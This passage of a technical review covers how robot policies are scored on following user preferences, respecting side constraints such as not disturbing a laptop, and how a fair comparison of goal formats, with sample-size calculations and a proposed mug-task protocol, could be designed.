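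Hong and colleagues avoid undefined labels by giving the robot two possible styles, such as grasping a cup low or high, and setting a numerical threshold between them. They set each threshold from demonstrations of other tasks and fix it before testing the new task. Preference following is the share of all runs, including failed ones, that fall on the side of the threshold the user requested.

| Choice | What the threshold applies to | Threshold | Followed, ordinary fine-tuning | Followed, new method |
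|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp low or high | Height of gripper relative to the object | 6.8 cm | 59% | 90% |
| Release low or high | Height to which the object was lifted | 12.5 cm | 53% | 81% |
| Narrow or wide detour | Largest sideways departure from a straight path | 15.0 cm | 57% | 75% |
| Grasp from side or top | Wrist angle | 41.2° | 61% | 90% |
| Place in centre or corner | Distance from the middle of the receptacle | 5.4 cm | 67% | 83% |
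| Average | | | 59.4% | 83.8% |

The abstract gives the new method's average as 84.8%, but the five results average 83.8%, the figure in the main text.

A robot that ignored the commands would score about 50% on this measure, because Hong and colleagues tested both commands equally often. Ordinary fine-tuning completed 88.0% of the tasks but scored 59.4% here, only slightly better than ignoring the user. An accuracy of 59.4% corresponds to about 0.03 bits of information about the user's choice, out of a possible 1 bit, and 83.8% corresponds to about 0.36 bits. Placing an object in the centre or the corner is really a matter of end state, but excluding that task hardly changes the averages, which become 57.5% and 84.0%.

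With the new method, the robot learns a new task from demonstrations that include both styles but are not labelled by style. Hong and colleagues first use labelled demonstrations of other tasks to train a network both to follow a preference and to recognise one in a recording. The network then labels the new demonstrations, identifying the style correctly in 96.4% of them, and the policy trains on those labels.

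The results for grasp height show why preference following needs a separate score from task completion. Before any training on the new task, the policy completed it 85% of the time and grasped at the requested height 88% of the time. Training on the new demonstrations without labels raised completion to 95% but lowered preference following to 50%. Judged by completion alone, this would look like an improvement, although the robot no longer responded to the user's preference. With the network's own labels, completion stayed at 95% and the policy followed the preference in 90% of runs. When the researchers shuffled those labels at random, preference following fell to 55%, so the benefit came from correct labels, not from the extra text.

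The method also worked on a real robot arm. One robot learned to pass either near an obstacle or far from it while carrying objects, and applied the same preference when pushing a bowl. Another learned a preference for direct or bank shots in air hockey and applied it to billiards. Across both tests, the robot followed the preference in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 of 40 after ordinary fine-tuning.

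Hong and colleagues' simulated robot followed both preferences in 93.8% of runs when asked for two at once. Li and colleagues found a rate of 25.0% for combined preferences, but the two results are not directly comparable. Hong and colleagues' demonstrations included all four combinations of preferences, while the policy in Li and colleagues' benchmark had never seen its two preferences together.

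Thresholds make the scoring transparent and repeatable, but they discard information. The demonstrated wide detours swung out by 20 to 25 cm, and the threshold is 15 cm. A robot that swings out by 15.1 cm passes and one at 14.9 cm fails, although no user could tell the two apart. The measure also uses the distance from a straight path, not from the obstacle, so in the mug task a robot could swing out widely before it reached the laptop, cross over the keyboard and still get credit for a wide detour.

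### Criteria that people choose themselves

In the studies so far, the experimenters decided which means to score. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name some of the criteria. Annotators watched videos of two robot runs and chose the better one on each of several criteria, such as speed, carefulness or hygiene. For a task in which the robot put toast on a plate, they wrote the criteria themselves and came up with 41 different labels across 295 pairs of runs. The researchers set the criteria in advance for the other three real-robot tasks.

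Separate criteria make it easier to judge runs that are good in different ways. One robot might use a spatula and drop the toast, while another delivers it with its bare gripper, which is less hygienic. Two annotators could reasonably disagree about which run is better overall, but they would probably agree on which is more hygienic.

A network learns from these choices to score runs on each criterion. It uses the same choice model as Jeon and colleagues, with two options and β = 1. A difference of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring run, and a difference of 3 to 95%. The policy then trains on recorded runs with their scores written into the prompt. To use the policy, someone writes a prompt asking for high scores on the criteria that matter. The toast policy's prompt had only five criteria, so many of the annotators' 41 labels must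 have been merged or left out, which could drop an unusual concern.

The method succeeded in 75% of real-robot trials on average, compared with 37% for the next best method. A policy trained on overall preferences, with a similar number of judgments, reached 34%. On the toast task, the rates were 70% and 10%. However, Torne and colleagues report only one success rate for each real task, with no separate rate for carefulness or hygiene. They mention that some of the other policies put plates in the right places but often dropped them, which suggests that carefulness affects the result. But we can't tell from the 75% how much of the gain came from doing the tasks in a better way and how much came from finishing more of them.

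Their simulations measure one aspect of the means, speed, separately. A robot had to put a nut on the right-hand of two pegs quickly, but its demonstrations included fast runs only for the left-hand peg. The policy with separate criteria for peg and speed put the nut on the right-hand peg at a speed nobody had demonstrated for that peg. It succeeded every time and took about a third less time than the policies trained on overall preferences.

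This approach comes closest to asking people what they want, but the annotators judged recordings to train a policy rather than instructing a robot and then checking whether it did what they wanted.

### What these scores can say about goal formats

Li and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, and Torne and colleagues all express preferences in words. Their results show how well a policy follows language about how to do a task, and how much that depends on the policy's training. They don't compare goal formats, so a low score doesn't mean that a drawing would have worked better.

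Their tests suggest that any ranking of goal formats would depend on which ways of doing the task the experimenter chose to test. Among the five choices of Hong and colleagues, for example, a robot given only a goal image should score about 50% on detours, however well it interprets images, but it could do well on placing an object in the centre or the corner. A path drawn from above could help with both the detour and the placement, but not with the height of the grasp.

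## Does the robot respect the user's side constraints?

If the experimenter's definition of success covers only the mug, a robot that knocks a laptop off the table before putting the mug on the right spot still succeeds. Pham (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, measured how much a success rate can miss when simulated robots follow spoken-style directions through buildings. In the usual test, a robot that hits an obstacle slides along it and continues. A program that steered the robots away from collisions raised the share of collision-free successes by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points but left the success rate unchanged.

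Users state some side constraints, such as "never hold coffee over the laptop", and take others for granted, such as not breaking the laptop. A robot may also make unrequested changes that may or may not matter, such as sliding a pen across the table.

Stated constraints, constraints that users take for granted, and unrequested changes need different tests. An experimenter can check a stated constraint against its wording, as LIBERO-PeRM does with preferences about what to avoid. For constraints that users take for granted, the experimenter has to decide beforehand what any user would object to. Comparing the scene before and after reveals unrequested changes, but not whether anyone minds them.

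### The second orange

Mahadevan and colleagues found unrequested changes when they turned edited pictures into robot code. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the series of pictures a user had made, data about the objects and their positions, and a short list of robot skills such as "pick", "place" and "turn on faucet". They then asked it to write a program to carry out the user's changes. They prompted it ten times for each of four tasks and judged the code, not a robot's movements.

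| Task | Successful translations | Unrequested changes |
|---|---|---|
| Put a red apple in a bowl | 10 of 10 | None reported |
| Sort three apples into two bowls | 10 of 10 | None reported |
| Put a bowl in the sink, put an orange in it and turn on the faucet | 8 of 10 | Second orange moved into a second bowl in 6 runs |
| Stack a donut on a plate with another donut | 7 of 10 | Code to rearrange spoons in 3 runs |

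Eight of the ten runs succeeded, and six moved the second orange. At most two of those six can have been failures, so at least four successful runs also moved the second orange. That leaves two to four runs that washed the right orange and left the other one alone. For the donut task, the three runs with spoon code may be the three failures.

The errors arise because a series of pictures shows the goal without specifying the actions, so the model has to infer them by comparing each picture with the one before. It has to treat every difference as something to do, so if it wrongly detects a difference, it adds an unwanted action. Identical objects make this harder, because the model has to match each orange in one picture to the same orange in the next. Mahadevan and colleagues noticed that the code often defaulted to the first of several duplicates, such as "plate 1".

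If the user's pictures showed the second orange staying where it was, the model misread them. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, and a simple check might also have caught many of them. The editor already logs which objects change between steps to highlight them for the user, so a program could use that log to reject any code that moves other objects.

Overly exact matching can cause unwanted changes too, as when Sundaresan and colleagues' goal-image policy kept retrying and knocked objects off the table.

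### Two robots and a laptop

Suppose two robots each attempt the mug task 100 times. A run violates a constraint if the laptop moves more than 5 mm or the mug tilts more than 15 degrees.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered, no violation | 62 | 6 |
| Delivered, with a violation | 18 | 3 |
| Not delivered, no violation | 14 | 89 |
| Not delivered, with a violation | 6 | 2 |
| **Success rate** | 80% | 9% |
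| **Violation rate** | 24% | 5% |
| **Success without violation** | 62% | 6% |

As with route preferences, the separate success and violation rates don't determine how often a robot succeeds without a violation. With an 80% success rate and a 24% violation rate, robot A's rate of success without violation could be anywhere from 56% to 76%.

Robot B has the lower violation rate, but this could be only because it is usually idle. Suppose robot B never touched anything in 85 of its runs and robot A failed to move in 6. In the runs where each robot did something, robot B had a violation in 5 of 15 (33%) and robot A in 24 of 94 (26%).

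Real policies can also appear safe because they do little. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026) tested vision-language-action models (VLAs) on 200 simulated household tasks, such as removing an object from crowded tableware without toppling anything. Policies with no training on these tasks had no violations in 78% to 83% of runs, but succeeded in less than 2%. They never touched a relevant object in half to four fifths of the violation-free runs.

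Training on safe demonstrations made π0.5 touch the objects in 84% of runs, up from 41%, and its violation rate in those runs fell from 54% to 21%. π0's violation rate in runs where it touched the objects also fell, but its overall violation rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8% because it touched them much more often. After training, 6% to 21% of each policy's successes still involved a violation.

### What counts as a violation?

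The limits of 5 mm and 15 degrees come from *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which scores runs on two existing sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, without changing the tasks. Besides moved bystander objects and tilted loads, it checks for excessive force, contact with furniture, slipping grasps, overloaded joints and the robot hitting itself. Each check applies only to tasks where it makes sense. For example, the tilt limit doesn't apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack, because that requires tilting the bottle.

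On LIBERO, the fifteen policies with success rates above 90% still had violations in 18% to 28% of runs. On the RoboCasa-365 kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of each policy's successes included a violation. The last column below is all successes on those kitchen tasks minus those with a violation.

| Policy | Success | Runs without violation | Successes with violation (share of all runs) | Success without violation |
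|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 20.1% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 40.7% | 26.3% | 20.9% |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 53.1% | 24.0% | 34.4% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 44.2% |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranks first of nine policies by success but sixth by runs without a violation. It ranks first again when only successes without a violation count, because it finishes many more tasks. A user who can tolerate a harmless failure but not a broken laptop might still prefer another policy.

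Fan and colleagues also measure how serious a violation is. For a measured quantity x with limit τ and a second, more serious value s, the severity is

min(1, (x − τ)/(s − τ)),

or zero if x is within the limit. For moved objects, τ is 5 mm and s is 10 mm. Pushing the laptop 6 mm scores 0.2, and pushing it 10 mm scores 1. Pushing it off the table also scores 1, so the scale separates a nudge from a push but not a push from a disaster.

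In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy violated a limit. The limits may forbid contact that the task requires, in which case the violations are weak evidence about the policies. Moderate changes to the limits mostly preserved the ranking of policies, but the absolute rates depend on where the limits are set.

*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) measures damage to objects. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some when it is exposed to too much force, heat or liquid. The thresholds are set for each object, so a paper cup can be more fragile than a pan. GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but in only 4% of runs without damage. It turned on a stove in 88% of runs, and in 8% without damage. All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which fits 25 runs per task rather than the stated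 30, but the gaps between overall and damage-free success are too large for this to matter.

The damage scores can also help train safer policies. Balaji and colleagues removed demonstrations in which any object's health fell below 95, trained policies on the rest, and tested them on a real robot arm. The tasks were pouring water near a laptop and shelving a cereal box among fragile objects. These policies behaved unsafely in 15% of runs, compared with 75% for policies trained on demonstrations from people who had seen no damage display. Completion rates were similar, at 75% and 70% respectively.

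*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes constraints in the success rate by ending a run at the first violation and counting it as a failure. On tasks that required avoiding a human hand holding an unfamiliar object, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10.0%. The other 39% or so failed without a collision. Under this rule, a robot that often collides can't score well, but ending the run leaves unknown whether the robot would have finished the task after the violation.

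A robot can also disturb an object without touching it, for example by pushing the notebook into the laptop. *VLSA* (2025) reports a collision avoidance rate alongside the success rate on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with an obstacle in each scene. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) notes that SafeLIBERO's collision test records whether the obstacle moved, and therefore logs direct contacts as well.

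Longer tasks give a robot more chances to do something wrong. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the number of violations by the number of occasions on which a rule applied, such as each grasp or release. On RoboCasa-365, this rate rose from about 0.03 for the shortest tasks to 0.075 for the longest, so policies were less reliable on each occasion in the longest tasks.

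Nearly all these figures come from simulation. Peng and colleagues ran matched tests on a real arm and found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates, but only 0.09 between simulated and real violation rates. The same kinds of accident happened on the real robot, but the simulated rate did not predict how often they happened.

The VLAs in these benchmarks all receive their tasks in language, so the scores can't show whether a goal image or a sketch would protect the laptop better. Most of the checks depend only on the robot and the scene, though, and would work with any format. Xie and colleagues used a goal image with a planner that had to avoid displacing other objects, but their experiment compared ways of reading the image, not goal formats.

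### Does it help to state the constraint?

Huang and colleagues added safety instructions to the prompt of a GR00T policy. In a short version, they told the robot that safety mattered more than success and that it should stop when unsure. In a longer version, they listed eight kinds of hazard.

| Prompt | Success | Runs with at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 43.9% | 71.8% |
| Short safety instructions | 26.4% | 69.4% |
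| Long safety instructions | 6.9% | 65.1% |

The long instructions lowered the success rate by 37 percentage points and the violation rate by less than 7. Huang and colleagues suggest that the prompts made the robot more conservative. The numbers fit that explanation poorly, because at least 58% of all runs with the long prompt both failed and had a violation. A robot that stopped when unsure should have failed mostly without violations. The unfamiliar text may instead have disrupted the policy, much as added preferences did in Li and colleagues' tests.

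Peng and colleagues trained a separate version of each policy for each way of stating the constraint, so that none faced unfamiliar prompts. One version received only the task, while the others also received the constraint, either as a sentence or as a logical formula. In the jar tasks, the robot had to close a jar before lifting it. In the stacking tasks, it had to handle stacked objects without toppling or dropping any. The table gives the share of runs without a violation, among runs in which the robot touched a relevant object.

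| Policy | Jar: not stated | Jar: sentence | Jar: formula | Stack: not stated | Stack: sentence | Stack: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 69.2% | 69.7% | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 51.4% | 64.0% | 56.6% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 40.5% |
| SmolVLA | 30.3% | 41.6% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 24.6% | 19.2% |

Stating the rule helped every policy on the jar tasks, and stating it as a sentence helped more than stating it as a formula. Stating the rule helped in two of six cases on the stack tasks. One possible reason is that "close it first" gives the robot a specific action, while "don't drop anything" doesn't explain how. Peng and colleagues caution that the two groups of tasks differ in several ways.

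The experiment also doesn't show that the policies would follow a new constraint. Every demonstration followed the rule, so a policy could learn the safe behaviour without using the rule as input. A stricter test would change the constraint between runs, for example by forbidding the space above the laptop in one run and the space above the notebook in the next.

### Clues in the scene

Users leave many constraints unsaid, so some researchers have tried to infer them, for example from the state in which people have left a room. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people must have avoided walking on it, and the robot should too.

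*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* turns this reasoning into an algorithm that simulates the past. For each possible reward function r, it considers what people with those preferences might have done before the robot arrived, and how likely they were to leave the scene as it is now:

P(s₀ | r) = Σ P(past behaviour | r),

where the sum covers every past that ends in the present scene s₀. Reward functions that make this scene likely become more credible. A clean carpet that nobody had any reason to cross is about equally likely either way, so it reveals almost nothing.

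In the mug task, the clue might be a clean keyboard. Suppose a user who doesn't mind carrying coffee over the laptop does so and spills some on 1% of trips, while a user who does mind always goes around. If the robot starts at 50%, a clean keyboard after 10 trips raises its probability that the user minds to only 53%. After 200 trips, it rises to 88%. To interpret the clue, the robot has to know roughly how long people have been using the room.

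The main danger is that the robot mistakes an accident for a preference. In this simple model, a single coffee stain would prove that the user doesn't mind spills, even though careful people spill things too. A pen that rolled under the laptop could also look as if someone wanted it there. Allowing for human error in the model weakens these conclusions, but it also makes a clean keyboard weaker evidence that the user wants it kept clean.

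### Paths that nobody took

Demonstrations provide another clue, because a person who could have taken a short route and didn't may have had a reason. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the robot already knows the goal and looks for constraints that explain the difference between what people did and what the goal alone would predict. Given a set of constraints C, the probability of a path τ is

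P(τ | C) = exp(r(τ)) / Z(C)

if τ breaks none of them, and zero otherwise. Z(C) is the sum of exp(r) over all permitted paths. Forbidding paths that nobody used makes Z(C) smaller, so the demonstrated paths become more likely. As *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the procedure, it starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that raises the likelihood most.

Suppose the mug can go left of the laptop, right of it or over it, and all three routes score equally well. Ten demonstrations all go left or right. Each demonstrated route has a probability of 1/3 without a constraint and 1/2 if the space above the laptop is forbidden, so the constraint makes the ten demonstrations (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely.

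But if all ten demonstrations go left, the best explanation by this measure also forbids going right, even though the user may only have been standing on the left. The method needs a rule for when to stop adding constraints, or it will treat habits as prohibitions. It can also miss a real constraint, because one careless demonstration over the laptop gives the true constraint a probability of zero.

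The robot can also only find constraints on its list of candidates. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) extends the method to continuous movement by dividing it into a grid, so the result depends on the grid. A person may also keep the mug far from the laptop because the arm sometimes jerks, not because the nearby space is off limits. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) accounts for this by estimating the person's tolerance for risk together with the constraints.

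An experiment on inferred constraints should separate inference errors from planning errors. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) has a useful design with two conditions. In the first, a model infers a user's preference from demonstrations and then plans with it. In the second, the planner receives the true preference. If the plans are better in the second condition, inference errors caused the difference, and any remaining errors come from the planner.

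### Penalising avoidable change

A robot can also try to disturb as little as possible without guessing what the user wants. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) builds such a penalty from a baseline, meaning a scene to compare with, and a measure of how far the actual scene departs from it. In simplified form, the robot maximises

task reward − β × (departure from the baseline),

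where β sets how much disturbance matters.

Comparing the scene with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing allows for changes the user makes. For example, if the user picks up the pen during the run, the robot isn't penalized, because the pen would have moved anyway. If the baseline were the scene at the start, the robot would gain by taking the pen back and returning it to its old place.

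The measure of departure from the baseline also matters. If the penalty depends only on whether the robot can still restore the baseline, breaking one cup incurs the full penalty and breaking a second adds nothing. Relative reachability instead counts the scenes the robot could have reached from the baseline but no longer can. Breaking a second cup increases that count, so it adds to the penalty. Sliding a pen adds little or nothing, since the robot can slide it back.

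The penalty still doesn't reflect which changes the user cares about. With a large β, the robot may refuse to move the mug at all, and with a small one, it may let the keyboard get wet in order to deliver the coffee quickly. The penalty also applies only to changes in the scene, so the robot isn't penalized for carrying the coffee over the laptop without spilling any, even if the user said never to do that.

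## What would a fair comparison of goal formats need?

No experiment described so far had the same people use all five goal formats and then scored the end state, the means and the side constraints separately. The studies also differ in who set the goal, who wrote the specification, how practised that person was and how much training the policy had in each format. Their results therefore can't simply be combined into one ranking.

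### Goals that the experimenter hands out

In most studies, the experimenter chooses the goal. This gives every trial a known right answer, but it tests how well people transcribe somebody else's goal.

Shaikh and Goodrich (2017) ran such a test in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*. Twenty-four people chose routes on a map for a robot that had to avoid obstacles and enemies. Each task came with a written command, for instance that the commander needed a quick and safe path. With three of the four interfaces, people set a balance between "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely" by mixing coloured dots, moving sliders or pointing to a place in a triangle, and the program picked the precomputed route that fitted it best. With the fourth, people built the route themselves from waypoints, much as they would in a trajectory sketch.

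Accuracy was the cosine similarity between the balance h that the experimenters had in mind and the balance u that the participant chose:

h · u / (‖h‖ ‖u‖).

The three balance interfaces all reached at least 90%, but a participant could score high on some commands without changing anything. The program started by highlighting a route that gave the three aims equal weight. If the command was "quick and safe", with half the weight on each, leaving the equal setting alone would already score 82%.

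Waypoints were slower and less accurate than the other interfaces, but the comparison was uneven because people using waypoints had to plan routes themselves. With the other interfaces, the program had already planned good routes. The result is weak evidence about how well drawn paths convey a goal.

The test would instead have given a language interface an unfair advantage, because participants could have copied out the command. An assigned goal is always presented to the user in some medium, which favors the goal format that matches it. Sundaresan and colleagues' artist had a similar advantage because they traced sketches from a photograph of the finished scene.

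The choice of goals can also favour one format. Li and colleagues limited their benchmark to preferences that people can express in language. That is reasonable for testing language policies, but a comparison of formats would also need preferences that are hard to put into words, such as a particular curved path around a laptop.

### Goals that users bring or discover

People instruct robots differently when the goal is their own. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, asked 61 people to instruct a simulated hospital robot. Thirty were assigned an outcome in which a patient must have ibuprofen and a doctor must have an X-ray file. The other 31 chose their own tasks. Words such as "then" and "next" appeared in 76.7% of the instructions for the assigned task and 22.6% of the others. The assigned outcome didn't specify an order, but many people seem to have added one.

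The groups were not randomly assigned, and the self-chosen tasks were probably simpler. The robot's plans for them averaged about 11 steps, compared with about 22 for the assigned task, so there were fewer steps to put in order. Still, a study that used only the assigned task would have poorly represented how people talk about tasks they choose themselves.

Self-chosen goals are harder to score than assigned ones. Li and Porfirio could check whether participants' step lists achieved both assigned outcomes, and 21 of 28 lists did after software had removed redundant steps. They couldn't check this for participants who chose their own goals, because only the participants knew what they wanted.

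People also behave differently on assigned and self-chosen tasks in web search. Russell and Grimes, in *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, found that people spent longer on their own searches than on assigned ones (an average of 287 seconds compared with 154) but made fewer distinct queries (1.36 compared with 1.83). Their own goals were looser, such as "find a leather jacket", while the assigned questions supplied search terms and made it clear when to stop. Russell and Grimes recommend testing both kinds of task. If robot users behave similarly, times measured on assigned tasks may underestimate how long people take to specify their own goals.

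Users may also work out what they want only after seeing what their specification leads to. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2019), 31 people each wrote between 10 and 38 traffic rules, such as one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid, for a robot in a simulated factory. A program then showed them up to 20 pairs of routes, marked with travel times and any broken rules.

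Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one route that departed from their original specification, and on average they preferred an alternative for 62% of the tasks they saw. Almost half said they wanted to change their rules. The robot's routes took 1.81 times as long under the original rules as they would have without any rules, and 1.55 times as long after the revisions.

Accepting at least one alternative in 20 choices proves little, since someone choosing at random would almost certainly accept at least one. But people who had written more rules accepted alternatives more often (a correlation of 0.51), which random choices wouldn't explain. If the experimenters had scored the robot against the first set of rules, they would have penalised routes that users preferred.

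### What does it mean when the user leaves something out?

A user might say "put the mug by the notebook" without mentioning tilt for any of three reasons. The mug may be empty, so tilt doesn't matter. The user may have forgotten that the mug is full, or may have assumed that no robot would tilt a full mug.

*Position* (2026), which argues that natural language shouldn't fully replace formal languages, makes similar distinctions. A speaker may not care about a detail, may trust the listener to choose well, or may have a latent preference that they discover only through feedback. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) adds that omissions are not random, because people often leave out what seems obvious to them. A sentence may therefore leave out details that matter a great deal.

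The scoring rule can decide the result. Suppose 100 users each give the robot a goal in a sentence that doesn't mention tilt. Thirty don't care about tilt, 60 assumed the mug would stay upright, and 10 wanted it upright but forgot to say so. If the robot tilts every mug, a scorer who treats silence as indifference will count 100 satisfied users, but only 30 are satisfied. If the robot keeps every mug upright, all 100 are satisfied, even though their sentences conveyed nothing about tilt.

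If the system interpreting a goal fills gaps well, its performance can hide what the format left out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested how language models fill such gaps, using 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. The models often guessed requirements missing from the prompt, but inconsistently. Putting every requirement into one prompt lowered performance, so telling users to state everything isn't a simple solution.

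Pictures have the reverse problem, because the experimenter has to find out which visible details the user meant. A comparison based only on omissions would favour photographs over sentences.

Asking users about their intent before they see the result is risky because the question can suggest a preference they didn't have. Few people would say no to "Should the mug stay upright?", even if they had never thought about it. Asking afterward keeps suggested preferences out of the specification, but users may object only to faults they could see. If they watched the mug arrive level, for example, they have had no reason to think about tilt.

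Having users rank short clips that differ only in the mug's position, route or tilt helps show which of these they care about. Users who don't care about the route should rank the two routes equally or switch between them when asked again. Comparing clips can itself create a preference, so a separate group should rank them without having specified a goal first. If both groups object to tilted mugs equally often, the wish for an upright mug probably didn't come from using a particular format.

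Li and Porfirio use their interface to ask more directly whether the robot has to perform each step or only achieve the same result. This question could be adapted to drawings by asking whether the robot has to follow a bend in the line or only reach the end.

### Skill and training

Who specifies the goal can matter as much as the format. In Xu and Wu's simulated tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 38.0% with complete instructions to 18.8% with a wish that named no objects or destinations. A researcher who knows the policy would write complete instructions, while a visitor might well just state the wish. If the researcher also supplies the drawings, the study measures what an expert can do with each format.

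Practice can also change how formats rank. Wilde and colleagues' participants included 21 newcomers and 10 people who had used the system once before. The newcomers wrote rules that varied more in how much they slowed the robot, and they gained more from revising them. A format that does badly after five minutes of practice may do well after a week, so a study should test both beginners and practiced users or limit its claim to beginners.

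Equal training is harder to arrange. Giving each format its own copy of the policy, trained on the same recordings, still leaves the luck of each training run. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) writes a method's success rate as

p(success | data) = ∫ p(success | w) p(w | data) dw,

where w is the set of network weights that training produces. Repeating the robot trials with one trained network gives a better estimate of p(success | w), but leaves open how much another training run would change the result. If the sketch copy beats the language copy, the cause may be the format or a lucky w.

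Training one network on all five formats avoids this, but the network may still learn some formats better than others, as *MolmoAct* may have done with drawn lines. Using the same number of examples for each format doesn't guarantee that the network learns them equally well, because VLAs have already been trained on a lot of language and probably far fewer gripper paths.

### How many trials are enough?

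*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) finds that papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals. The 95% interval around a success rate near 50% is about ±30 percentage points with ten trials, according to *RoboLab* (2026), and about ±10 points with 100.

The number needed to compare two formats depends on the gap between their true success rates, p₁ and p₂. For independent trials, it is approximately

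n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

per format. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For rates of 50% and 67%, this gives

7.84 × (0.250 + 0.221) / 0.0289 ≈ 128,

or about 130 trials per format. Gu and colleagues reported these two rates for drawn paths without and with heights, from about 60 trials each. If the trials were independent and the true rates were the same, an experiment of that size would have only about an even chance of detecting the gap.

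Matching can reduce the number. The experimenter runs both formats with the same intent from the same starting scene and counts how often only one of them succeeds. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives the number of matched pairs as

[1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²)]² / δ²,

where d is the share of pairs with different outcomes and δ is the gap in success rates. If d is 0.3 and δ is 0.17, this comes to about 80 pairs. The table compares this with other cases, including one from *Physical AI* (2026) and one from *PhAIL* (2026).

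| Gap to detect | Design | Trials per format |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 67% | Independent trials | About 130 |
| 50% and 67% | Matched pairs, different outcomes in 30% | About 80 |
| 50% and 67% | Independent trials, corrected for all ten pairs of five formats | About 220 |
| 60% and 70% (*Physical AI*) | Independent trials | About 356 |
| Any 5-point gap (*PhAIL*) | Matched pairs | 600 to 1,500 |

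These figures assume that the trials, or matched pairs, are independent. Repeated trials by the same user, as in Mahadevan and colleagues' comparison of pictures and typing, usually aren't. If each user completes m trials with a correlation of ρ between them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10 trials per user and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from 130 trials to 247. It is therefore better to have many users with a few trials each.

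Researchers can sometimes stop testing earlier. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a statistical test that lets them check results as they come in and uses partial credit as well as success or failure. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that this approach can reduce the amount of testing by up to 70%. In a comparison of goal formats, though, a single score for partial progress could hide whether the robot missed the spot or spilled the coffee.

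*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends alternating the conditions within a session and not telling the evaluator which one is running. It describes a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials but, after the laboratory was reorganised, in none of 8 from the same starting scenes. If a comparison of goal formats had run its language trials before the reorganisation and its sketch trials after it, language would have looked far better, however many trials were run.

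They also recommend writing detailed success criteria in advance and having someone else do the scoring. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called it a failure and one called it a success. Finally, they ask researchers to report raw counts. If one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, their success rates are 83% and 65%, but there is still about an 11% probability that the second is better.

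### A protocol for the mug task

The following design is a proposal that nobody has run. It uses the 64 intents from the six-bit example, which combine 16 spots, a route around or over the laptop, and whether the mug has to stay upright.

1. **Fix the scores.** One researcher writes the limits, for example a mug within 3 cm of its spot and a tilt of no more than 15 degrees, and another applies them. The end state, route and tilt each get their own score. A fourth score counts runs that satisfy the whole intent.
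2. **Train one policy on all five formats.** Each format gets the same number of examples from the same recordings. The recordings include both routes and both level and tilted mugs in the same scenes, so the policy can't infer these from the table. The researchers train it three times and spread the trials across the three networks.
3. **Recruit 130 users.** Everyone practises each format for five minutes and later uses all five, in an order that varies between users.
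4. **Assign an intent without a sentence or a traceable picture.** For each format, the user receives a new intent and learns it by sorting video clips into acceptable and unacceptable runs, with a computer correcting mistakes. The clips come from a different camera angle. The user continues only after sorting a full set correctly.
5. **Collect the specification.** The user edits a camera picture, draws the finished scene on a blank page, draws a path, guides the arm or speaks freely. Nobody improves the result or selects the best of several attempts.
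6. **Show it to three people who don't know the intent.** Their answers provide the human-reader reference.
7. **Run the robot.** The formats alternate within each session, and the person resetting the table knows neither the intent nor the format.
8. **Let the user correct it.** The user watches the run and may revise the specification twice in the same format. The clock includes specifying, watching and revising, and the first and final attempts have separate scores.
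9. **Repeat with the user's own wish.** The user decides where the mug should go and what else matters, without listing it first. After the run, the user ranks clips that differ in one respect and says whether each omitted detail was unimportant, forgotten or assumed.

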